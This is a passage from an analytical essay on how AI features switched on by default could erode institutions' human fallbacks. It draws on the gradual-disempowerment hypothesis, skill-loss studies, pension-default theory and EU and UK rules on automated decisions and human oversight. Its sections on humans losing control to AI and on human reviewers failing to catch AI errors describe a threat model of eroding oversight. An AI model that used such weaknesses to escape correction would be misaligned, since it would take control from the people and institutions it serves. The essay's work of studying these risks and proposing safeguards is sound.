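A caseworker who accepts a wrong AI answer affects one application for housing. But if the office stops training people to assess applications, eventually nobody there will recognise a wrong answer, and managers will struggle to stop using the AI even if they want to. The worry that defaults could put many institutions in this position builds on the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

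### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without human participation. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, and companies need them as staff and customers. People can therefore press for what they want by withholding their labour or money, as well as by voting. If AI did most of the work, people would have much less labour and money to withhold.

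Taxation is one example. A government that depends on taxes on wages has good reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

In this account, no AI has to seek power and nobody has to plan the outcome. Managers and officials who keep people in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI lose out to those who do not. A government could try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, so people's loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist further losses in others. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible. A conference version of the paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, says nobody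 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

This is a hypothesis about the future, and relying on AI does not by itself confirm it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of several routes to catastrophe, stresses that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. The danger it describes is that people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and change how they use AI, which goes far beyond reading AI-written meeting notes.

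*Gradual Disempowerment* explains the spread of AI mainly by competition, with managers choosing AI because it is cheaper or better. Defaults would add another route, in which AI spreads because it is already switched on and nobody turns it off. The paper does not discuss default settings. It comes closest when it warns that people may have no viable way to opt out of AI's effects on culture.

### From a default to a lost fallback

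On this second route, AI enters an institution without anyone deciding to adopt it, people reorganise their work around it, the institution stops maintaining a human fallback, and switching the AI off becomes hard. Each step makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it.

Institutions already get AI features without deciding to adopt them. In 2026, GitHub and Google switched on AI features for customers that had never changed the settings, and Microsoft's experience with login security suggests that a great many customers never change their settings.

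There is less evidence that people then reorganise their work. In the Copilot trial, employees soon changed how they handled email but spent as much time in meetings as before. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) mentions a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. The argument predicts this kind of change, but the finding does not show that defaults caused it, since a company that redesigns jobs around AI has probably thought about AI a good deal.

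An institution can lose its human fallback when it loses staff, skills or procedures. Our council's clerk might get worse at taking minutes, or retire and be replaced by someone who has never taken any. The council might also stop scheduling the two hours it takes to write them up. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm's AI output can hide how much it still depends on human review, training and competence. The council's minutes would look just as good even if nobody there could still write them.

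The evidence is mixed on whether institutions are already losing their next generation of experts. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. If firms hire fewer beginners, they will later have fewer senior people able to check the AI's work. But the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, cites research by the Budget Lab at Yale that found no meaningful relationship between an industry's exposure to AI and its layoffs up to August 2025. These findings could both be true, because firms can reduce their junior staff by leaving posts unfilled, without laying anyone off. The think tank also cites a large survey from January 2026 that found no detectable drop in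 job openings in occupations exposed to generative AI, which is harder to reconcile with a general collapse in hiring.

The idea that AI features become harder to switch off over time is mostly conjecture. GitHub expected some disruption when it finally gave employers a switch for Copilot's agent mode, so it left the feature on for the sake of people who already used it. Nobody has measured how that disruption grows over the years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a much longer chain of effects, in which officials come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more to AI, people's abilities wither, and eventually nobody can contest the AI's decisions. The scenario involves a government around 2049 with AI far more capable than an office assistant, and its later steps are argued without data.

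### Skill loss after AI assistance

Researchers have studied skills more than anything else an institution needs to fall back on people. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop suggests a rapid loss of skill, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are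 to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

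| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after AI than before it, but a modest decline could have gone undetected. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio before adjusting for differences between patients was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

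The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation resembles a sudden outage, when staff who use AI every day must work without it, while the Norwegian one is closer to a planned return to human work. A hospital could be vulnerable to an outage and still be able to give up the AI over a few months.

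Short experiments allow firmer conclusions about cause and effect, though only about small tasks. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants worked on 11 fraction problems. Some participants were given an AI assistant that had access to the answers. Everyone then had to solve three more problems alone. Those who had been given the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so the gap could reflect lower effort as well as lower ability.

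The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, although the groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger gap when 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. These programmers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had, and this may be the more likely way for an institution to lose its fallback.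 A new clerk may never learn to take minutes, whereas an experienced clerk who stops taking them will probably remember how for years.

Some evidence points the other way. A trial gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. When all of them later worked without it, those who had used AI did better than the rest by about a third of a standard deviation, according to the newsletter The Signal. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that only senior lawyers outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them scored either well or poorly, as if AI had taught some of them and done the work for others. Yao also cites a study of call-centre workers who, after using an AI assistant, handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

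The patent lawyers' experience may be weak evidence about AI that arrives by default. According to the design in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers in the AI group were first trained on the tool, and a default does not provide that training.

The closest evidence on defaults comes from a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Making AI help easier to request led people to request more of it, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. A default also makes help easier to get, since nobody has to look for it or ask permission. But the people who asked for help may have been weaker at the puzzles anyway, and the study linked skill more closely to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked. Defaults can discourage that reasoning, since a clerk who finds finished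 notes after every meeting has little occasion to think about what was decided.

The evidence suggests that people can learn less or perform worse when AI does their thinking for them, but it doesn't show that this usually happens at work. No study has followed a default setting from its introduction to the point where an institution could no longer do a task without AI.

### A model of 100 AI functions

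An invented example shows how small yearly risks could add up. Suppose vendors add 100 AI functions, such as taking minutes, drafting letters and ranking applicants, to software that a group of similar institutions already uses. Under opt-in, the institutions have 20 of the functions active, and under opt-out they have 90. Every year, each active function has a 5% chance of losing its human fallback, and no institution rebuilds a fallback it has lost. On average:

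functions without a fallback = active functions × (1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years)

After five years, about 22.6% (1 − 0.95^5) of the switched-on functions have lost their fallback, which is about 5 functions under opt-in and about 20 under opt-out. The table also includes a case in which the opt-in institutions switch on the other 70 functions after two years.

| Functions without a human fallback | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
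|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, 90 active | 20.4 | 36.1 | 57.7 |
| Opt-in, 20 active throughout | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Opt-in, 90 active after two years | 14.5 | 31.6 | 55.0 |

If the opt-in institutions never catch up, the default makes a large and growing difference. If they catch up after two years, the gap shrinks from 5.9 functions in year five to 2.7 in year twenty. From then on, they follow the same path as the opt-out institutions, about 19 months behind, so the default makes the loss of control happen sooner but doesn't change where it leads.

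The model assumes that defaults cause losses, so it cannot show that they do. Opt-out institutions start with 90 active functions, so they lose 4.5 times as many fallbacks as institutions that stay at 20, whatever the yearly risk. That starting gap of 70 points is much larger than the average of 27 points researchers found for yes-or-no choices by individuals. With a 27-point gap, such as 50 functions active under opt-in and 77 under opt-out, the five-year losses would be about 11 and 17 fallbacks.

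The yearly risk of losing a fallback may also depend on how the AI arrived. An institution that decides on each function separately might plan how to manage without the AI. If such planning cut the risk to 2%, the opt-in institutions with 20 functions would lose about 2 fallbacks in five years instead of 5. But people may rely most heavily on the AI they asked for. If that raised the risk to 10%, these institutions would lose about 8.

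### Competition and cost would bring AI in anyway

Kulveit and colleagues' own argument gives a reason to doubt that defaults matter much. If AI does a job more cheaply, a company that waits for an administrator to opt in will fall behind its competitors and soon turn the AI on. Defaults would then affect only when companies adopt AI, as in the catch-up case. Pension enrolment followed a similar pattern, in that many people who were not enrolled automatically eventually signed up.

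Defaults would matter even less if AI spread slowly through institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around them. Rapid progress in AI since 2025 does not settle how fast organisations will change. On this view, a default shortens the approval stage, which was already quick. If a council would have taken six months to approve AI notes and then eight years to rebuild the clerk's job around them, switching the notes on automatically saves six months out of eight and a half years.

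This objection is probably right for companies in competitive markets, but it is weaker for public bodies. A town council won't lose residents to a rival because it writes minutes by hand, so it could go without AI for many years if nobody switched it on. Tight budgets would still push it towards AI, but more slowly than competition pushes a firm.

A difference in timing can also become permanent. Suppose that in year five a law requires institutions to keep every human fallback they still have. In the catch-up case, the gap of 5.9 functions would then remain unless institutions rebuilt the fallbacks they had lost. Even without such a law, the extra 19 months would give institutions time to learn from others' mistakes, though they might not use it.

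### Administrators can switch the AI off again

A setting is among the easiest things in an institution to reverse, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skills may recover too. In the model, if institutions rebuilt 20% of their lost fallbacks every year, the gap in the catch-up case would fall from about 6 functions in year two to less than one by year ten.

But switching the AI off does not restore a fallback if the clerks who did the work have retired. Rebuilding one takes money and time, and usually someone who still knows the work well enough to teach it. This should be quick for meeting minutes and very slow for a specialised job such as assessing complicated benefit claims. Even with rebuilding, institutions that consistently run more AI would have more lost fallbacks. At the same 20% rate of rebuilding, institutions with 20 active functions would settle at about 4 lost fallbacks,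 and those with 90 at about 18.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment also underestimate how people will respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, as if people would lose their influence without serious opposition. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and more recently American screenwriters, who went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Workers who can organise might force an institution to keep its human fallback.

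Defaults could make resistance to AI, such as strikes, harder to start. Workers usually strike against a decision that somebody made, and when a setting changes overnight they may not be able to identify either the decision or the person who made it. But people often resent help they did not ask for, so an intrusive default might provoke opposition that a quiet purchase would have avoided. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is stronger.

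Jedlička also describes how reversal can become harder. Once organisations have spent money on a technology and built routines around it, they can become locked in even if it isn't the best one available. Railways are a classic example, but they also show the limits of lock-in. Britain settled a long dispute over track width by law in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War and later replaced them with a single standard, so tracks could be changed when people had a strong enough reason.

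### Unused AI displaces nobody

An unused AI feature cannot erode anyone's skills, and many people with access to AI seldom use it. Suppose institutions in the model use all 20 functions they would have chosen themselves, but only one in five of the 70 turned on by default. The default then adds 14 functions in use instead of 70. After five years, opt-out institutions have lost about 8 fallbacks and opt-in institutions about 5, a much smaller gap than when institutions use every function.

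This objection works well against access defaults, which include most of the changes that vendors made in 2026. It works less well against operating and decision defaults, because the AI runs whether or not anyone opens it. For example, if AI notes become the official minutes unless someone objects, they take effect even if no one reads them. Low use would then be a concern, because it would mean that nobody was checking.

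### Office assistance is not authority

Most AI that institutions get through default settings drafts, summarises or suggests. It cannot set a budget, dismiss an employee or refuse someone a home. People could lose the ability to write minutes and still control a council. The model weights its 100 functions equally, but in a real institution a few would matter far more than the rest.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests one way influence could shift before AI has any formal authority. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams do better in the market but produce work that reflects people's values less, important work could drift away from what people want even while humans still approve all of it. This is a conjecture, and it requires the teams' human members to give up much of their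 judgement.

An institution can also give authority to an assistant through its own procedures. Suppose a vendor supplies a tool that ranks housing applicants. The office treats the ranking as advice at first, but after two busy winters a manager decides that it will stand unless a caseworker objects. The vendor's default brought the tool in, but the manager gave it authority, and others could have questioned that decision. Vendors' settings alone are therefore unlikely to take much control away from people in an institution. The risk is greater when managers add their own decision defaults on top of those settings.

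### Institutions were already weak

Another response is that people never had much control over many institutions. The Polish job centres' secret formula was not modern AI, and AI played no part in the New York hospitals' neglect of their drug presets. If residents cannot influence their council today, they have little influence to lose to AI.

Defaults are probably more powerful in institutions that are already weak, since an institution with nobody to review its settings will keep whatever the vendor chose. This weakness also makes the effects of defaults harder to measure. A researcher who finds in 2030 that an office cannot do a task without AI would need to know whether the office did the task properly in 2025.

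The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think AI could damage institutions in ways that make recovery harder. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that courts, universities and the press depend on people who develop expertise, take responsibility for decisions and challenge one another. In their view, AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people. A badly run university can improve if its members still argue about how to run it, but improvement becomes less likely if they each consult AI instead.

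Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion that AI systems are likely to destroy civic institutions is much stronger than the evidence on skills supports. The Copilot trial is also a small reason to doubt their claim about isolation, because employees with the assistant spent no less time in meetings. Still, they identify a risk that a count of lost fallbacks leaves out, since an institution could keep a trained person for every task and lose the habit of discussing what it is doing.

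### Telling a delay from a lasting effect

To find out whether defaults affect more than when institutions adopt AI, researchers would need to follow similar institutions for several years, ideally after randomly assigning them to opt-in or opt-out. They would also need to compare the two groups both on the same date and after equal time with AI. The second comparison is needed because, on any given date, opt-out institutions will have had AI for longer, so their staff may do worse without it even if the default only affected timing.

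| What to observe | If defaults only shift timing | If defaults have a lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI after several years | The opt-in group catches up | The opt-in group stays behind |
| Work without AI, after equal time with it | Both groups do equally well | The opt-out group does worse |
| Recovery after switching the AI off | Both groups recover at the same rate | The opt-out group recovers more slowly |

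Both groups might also do equally badly without AI. That would be evidence that AI itself weakens institutions, but not that the default made any lasting difference.

Measuring skill loss needs a similar comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a definition:

skill effect = quality of unaided decisions after repeated AI assistance − quality of the same people's decisions if they had never had it

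A negative result means that people have lost skill, or gained less than they would have without AI. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of AI use, so researchers have to use a comparison group to estimate how skilled people would have been without it. Without a comparison group, a before-and-after study of new staff could miss the problem, because they may improve with AI but would have improved more without it.

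Existing records don't measure this well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and show little about whether anyone is learning new ones. An institution's staffing records could help if they showed how many people had done each task unaided in the past year and how many beginners were learning it. Planned tests would be better still. For example, a council could have its clerk take the minutes of one meeting a year by hand and compare them with a recording.

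Researchers could use the vendors' own defaults as a partial test. Most of Microsoft's European customers will get Claude by default about eleven months after customers elsewhere. If their use of Claude reaches the same level about eleven months later, that would suggest that the default brought adoption forward. But it would show little about whether people could still do the work without AI, because employees without Claude would still have Copilot's other models. Google's automatic notes are more useful for testing that, since they can replace a job that a person used to do. Researchers could compare organisations of similar size, some that got the notes by default and some that did not. Once both groups used the notes about equally, researchers could ask each to run a month of meetings without them.

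## Which defaults could help keep humans in control, and at what cost?

Institutions are choosing default settings for AI now, years before anyone could finish comparing them. Economists have worked out when opt-in, opt-out or active choice serves people best, although they were thinking about pensions.

### The theory of the best default

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, model an employee whose ideal savings rate differs from the default. Until the employee changes the rate, the mismatch has a cost in every period:

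loss per period = κ × (ideal rate − default rate)²

The constant κ sets how much a mismatch matters. Because the mismatch is squared, a default twice as far from the ideal rate causes four times the loss. The effort of changing the rate varies, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet week. But many people give too much weight to effort they would make today, and wait too long.

In an invented example, an administrator has the wrong AI setting, which wastes 30 minutes of staff time a week. Correcting it takes 15 to 105 minutes, depending on the week, with an average of 60.

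total cost = average time spent on the change + 30 minutes × average weeks of waiting

| | Makes the change when it takes less than | Average wait | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator who never procrastinates | 88 minutes | 0.2 weeks | 58 minutes |
| Administrator who procrastinates | 30 minutes | 5 weeks | 173 minutes |
| Administrator who must choose at once | No limit | None | 60 minutes |

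Having to choose at once would save the procrastinator nearly two hours and take almost no time from the other administrator. But it would take an hour from every administrator whose setting was already right. With these numbers, making procrastinators choose is worthwhile only if the default is wrong for more than about 35% of them (60 ÷ 173).

Carroll and colleagues' results for pensions follow the same logic. A single default works well when people need similar things, and active choice works best when their needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate. If needs differ but people procrastinate only a little, the best default may be at one end of the range of options, because the people it suits badly lose enough by staying that they switch quickly. This goes against the usual advice to pick the default that the fewest people will want to change.

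Whether to set a default or ask people to choose also depends on who knows more about the decision. Most employees have a fair idea of how much they should save but know little about choosing investments, so Carroll and colleagues would let them choose their savings rate but put the money in default investments. An employer could divide decisions about AI in a similar way, letting each department decide whether it wants AI meeting notes but setting the security rules centrally.

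The model assumes that whoever sets the default wants what is best for the people it affects. A vendor that earns more when customers use more AI may not want that. The vendor knows its product better than its customers do, but they cannot tell whether it chose a setting because it works best for them or because it raises revenue. Active choice is safer here because no answer is preselected, although the vendor may still write the question customers are asked.

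### A drafting assistant, meeting notes and benefit decisions

A drafting assistant is the easiest case. Staff needs differ, but anyone who doesn't need the tool can easily ignore it, and users can read every draft before they send or share it. Once an institution has checked how the tool handles data, it can reasonably give everyone access, unless it pays for each user.

Automatic meeting notes need more care because they affect everyone in the room, and whether people want them depends on the meeting. Our council's parks committee may like them, but its personnel committee almost certainly would not. One default for the whole tenant would be wrong for many meetings, which is a reason for active choice. Asking before every meeting would soon annoy the clerk. Needs differ much less within a committee than between committees, so the council could instead ask each committee's chair once a year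 and keep the notes off until the chair answers.

Benefit decisions fit the model less well, because the person who bears the loss does not control the setting. Even a conscientious administrator may never notice that a default wrongly refuses people help, and so may have no reason to change it. The default should therefore protect the applicant, for example by letting the AI's approvals stand but sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

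Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 claims, proposes to grant 700 and refuse 300, and is right nine times out of ten in both groups. If caseworkers decide only the proposed refusals, they handle 300 claims instead of 1,000, including all 30 that the AI would have wrongly refused, but 70 wrong grants go through unreviewed. That may be acceptable for small weekly payments, but not for scarce council flats, because giving a flat to the wrong household takes it from another.

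### Approval by a named official

An institution can keep every new AI feature off until someone approves it, as GitHub's "Disabled" setting does for Copilot. But if no one is assigned to decide, useful features may stay off for years. Requiring a named official to decide by a deadline makes this closer to an active choice.

The employer that made new staff choose a pension contribution set a deadline but no penalty, and it quietly treated a missing form as a refusal. Even so, only 5% of new staff failed to return the form. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to reminders from the human resources department and to the rest of the packet, which included forms that employees had to submit by law. An institution could similarly add its AI settings to the paperwork an official already has to sign when renewing a software contract.

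*Nudging to donate organs* calls forced choice coercive and discusses MacKay and Robinson's objection that the decision may be hard. It still prefers forced choice to either default if the aim is for people to get what they would judge best. Coercion is a weak objection when the person choosing is an official whose job includes the decision, but the decision can still be hard. An official who does not know what an MCP server is will probably approve whatever the vendor recommends, which leaves the institution with the vendor's default.

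Approval can also be too broad. The consultant Robert Kirk told TechTarget about a large broker-dealer whose employees spent months agreeing on a list of words and phrases that a system should flag in emails. The firm then added a language-processing tool that flagged emails beyond that list, producing millions of alerts, far more than the staff could review. The firm shut the system down but still had to check the emails for violations. Approving each capability separately might have prevented this, but would have required many more approvals.

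### Permissions that expire

Approval normally lasts until someone withdraws it, even if the feature or the work has changed. With an expiry date, the feature switches off on that date unless an official renews the approval.

The evidence for this is indirect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that employers could make non-participants decide about their pension again every year, and they doubt that reminders would be enough. In one survey, 1,503 employees who had not joined their pension plan were asked, among other things, when they planned to enrol. Of the 123 who replied, and so must have thought about enrolling, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not reply. The 3.3% is only four people, but the result gives little reason to think that an annual email asking administrators to review their AI settings would achieve much.

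An expiry date does little to limit a power if renewal is automatic. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the EU's AI Act, gives the European Commission certain powers for five years. The Commission must report on how it has used them, but the powers then continue for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

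Renewal also takes time. An institution that spent half an hour a year renewing each of 90 AI functions would spend 45 hours. If only 15 of them ran unasked or made decisions, it could limit expiry to those and spend seven and a half hours. A permission that lapses in a busy week could leave staff without a tool they depend on. For decision defaults, it would be less disruptive if the AI went back to giving advice when the permission lapsed.

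### Notice before a change

Advance notice gives an institution time to decide, but it does not change what happens if the institution does nothing. The notice can also be very short. When Google gave Gemini default access to Gmail, Drive, Chat and Calendar in April 2026, the feature went live within one to three days of the announcement, according to TechTarget. Turning off access to a data source could take up to 48 hours, so an administrator who acted the next morning might still have been too late to prevent some processing.

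Contracts can do better by requiring the vendor to get the customer's approval before it adds certain AI functions, and to wait if the customer doesn't respond. Golsarry, the consultant who asked who had the authority to turn the AI on, thinks AI in business software should be opt-in whenever it changes how data is handled or increases the customer's risk. This rule is sensible because customers wouldn't have to approve every small update. But the vendor would usually judge whether a change was big enough to count, and a small council has little power to negotiate, though councils that buy software jointly would have more.

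### Regular work without AI

To maintain its staff's skills, an institution has to schedule some work without AI, because none of these settings does that. For example, caseworkers could decide a random 5% of housing applications without seeing the AI's answer.

If the AI normally saves 20 minutes per application, doing 50 out of every 1,000 by hand would add about 17 hours of work. It would also give the office a set of human decisions that the AI did not influence, which it would otherwise lack. The office could compare these with the AI's answers and, where they disagree, investigate who was right.

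The colonoscopy studies had mixed results on skill loss and don't show how much practice is enough. Fifty cases shared among ten caseworkers is five each, which may keep the procedure familiar but probably won't maintain judgement in difficult cases. Managers could also undermine the exercise by choosing easy applications, so the selection should be random. In a busy winter, managers will want to cut this work first because it seems deliberately inefficient.

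### What the law already requires

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to set up their systems so that, by default, they process only the personal data needed for each purpose. The requirement also covers how long an organisation keeps the data and who can see it. Responsibility falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, which for meeting notes is usually the customer. A European council could therefore be answerable for a default that its vendor chose, even if the council never opened the settings page.

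Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

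A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person is added at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a housing office that nearly always follows a ranking made outside the office.

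In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, in its Digital Omnibus. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council that appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but that Parliament did not yet have one and talks cannot start until it does. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

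The United Kingdom loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 and lets organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as the health information in many housing applications. A decision still counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it.

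This means that people in Britain have to ask for human review of most decisions. The evidence on defaults suggests that many won't ask, including some whose decisions would have been overturned.

#### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. These rules would not normally cover drafting assistants or meeting-notes tools. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help these people stay aware that they may trust the system too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

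Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields covered for stand-alone systems.

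Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installed a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules applied.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and gained time without fixing the Act, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems.

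The amendments also affect how well prepared overseers will be. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems will be stricter once it applies.

None of these laws gives people a general right to reach a human. The closest is a right in EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026. If a seller uses online tools such as chatbots, a consumer can ask for a human before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

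### School districts override the vendors

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States decided not to let vendors' settings determine pupils' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students.

These mandates have a practical advantage over reviewing settings one by one, because a rule about what pupils may do still applies when a vendor adds a feature. A district that wants its software to match the rule still has to find and turn off the features, and neither a rule nor a setting has much effect on how pupils use their phones at home.

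The theory of defaults favours New York's version in one respect, because a single rule for a seven-year-old learning to write and a 17-year-old preparing for a job is likely to suit one of them badly. But Los Angeles's rule is simpler to explain and enforce. A moratorium is also meant to end, and if the district has not chosen a replacement by then, the vendors' settings could apply after all.

### Lost benefits, outside tools and too many questions

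Keeping AI off means losing some benefits even when the decision is right. An employer with 1,000 staff that spent six months approving an assistant like Copilot would miss out on saving about 5,000 to 34,000 hours, going by the two estimates of time saved on email in the Copilot trial. Not all of those hours would have gone into useful work, but a committee that considers only the risks of approval will overlook them.

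Staff may also find AI elsewhere, as the Ontario physician did with Otter.ai. Suppose 240 employees would use an approved assistant every week, but their employer blocks it and 60 of them turn to personal accounts. AI use falls by three-quarters, but the employer can no longer see what data the remaining 60 paste in or correct their mistakes. Whether the block makes the institution safer depends on what those 60 people use AI for.

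Unapproved AI appears to be common. In a February 2026 poll by the accounting firm EY, 500 US technology and business executives indicated that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, according to TechTarget. The figure does not show whether departments were avoiding strict rules or had no rules to follow. Either way, an institution that quickly approves one decent tool gives its staff less reason to look for another.

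Too many requests for approval can defeat their purpose, as they did for the programmers who overlooked a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. Websites have caused the same problem by asking for consent to cookies, the small files that let them recognise visitors. White quotes the European Commission's aim of limiting "consent fatigue". Under the Council's proposal, sites would no longer need consent for some purposes, such as measuring their audience or keeping a device secure. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that sites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

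Institutions could apply both ideas to AI by no longer asking for approval of minor features and by requiring vendors to honor a refusal for a fixed period. Otherwise, an administrator who doesn't want a feature has to keep refusing it, and may never be asked again after accepting it once by accident.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Many of these protections rely on a person who can spot a bad decision. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies make matters worse, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the systems' mistakes to the officials who signed off on them.

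The experiments on deference to AI support much of this. But oversight may fail because of reviewers' working conditions, which an institution can change. The institution could show reviewers how the system reached a result, which the Polish job centres' software did not do. It could also ask them fewer and more meaningful questions than Claude Code does with its constant prompts.

Human reviewers can be useful even if they catch few errors by themselves, because an applicant can bring them a missing document or explain something the form had no room for. That is a good argument for a right to reach a human, but a weaker one for having an official confirm every decision in advance, since the official usually sees only the file the AI had.

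Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and in effect government algorithms would be off by default until the public approved them.

This could fail in the same way as the rules it replaces, because an agency might file a long justification that nobody reads. It would also be slow, and few small councils could run their own experiments. But demanding evidence about oversight is reasonable, and a basic test need not be expensive. A housing office could plant known errors among the AI's answers, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and count how many its caseworkers catch in a normal week. If the caseworkers miss most of the errors, the office should not let the AI's refusals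 stand just because a caseworker clicked to approve them.
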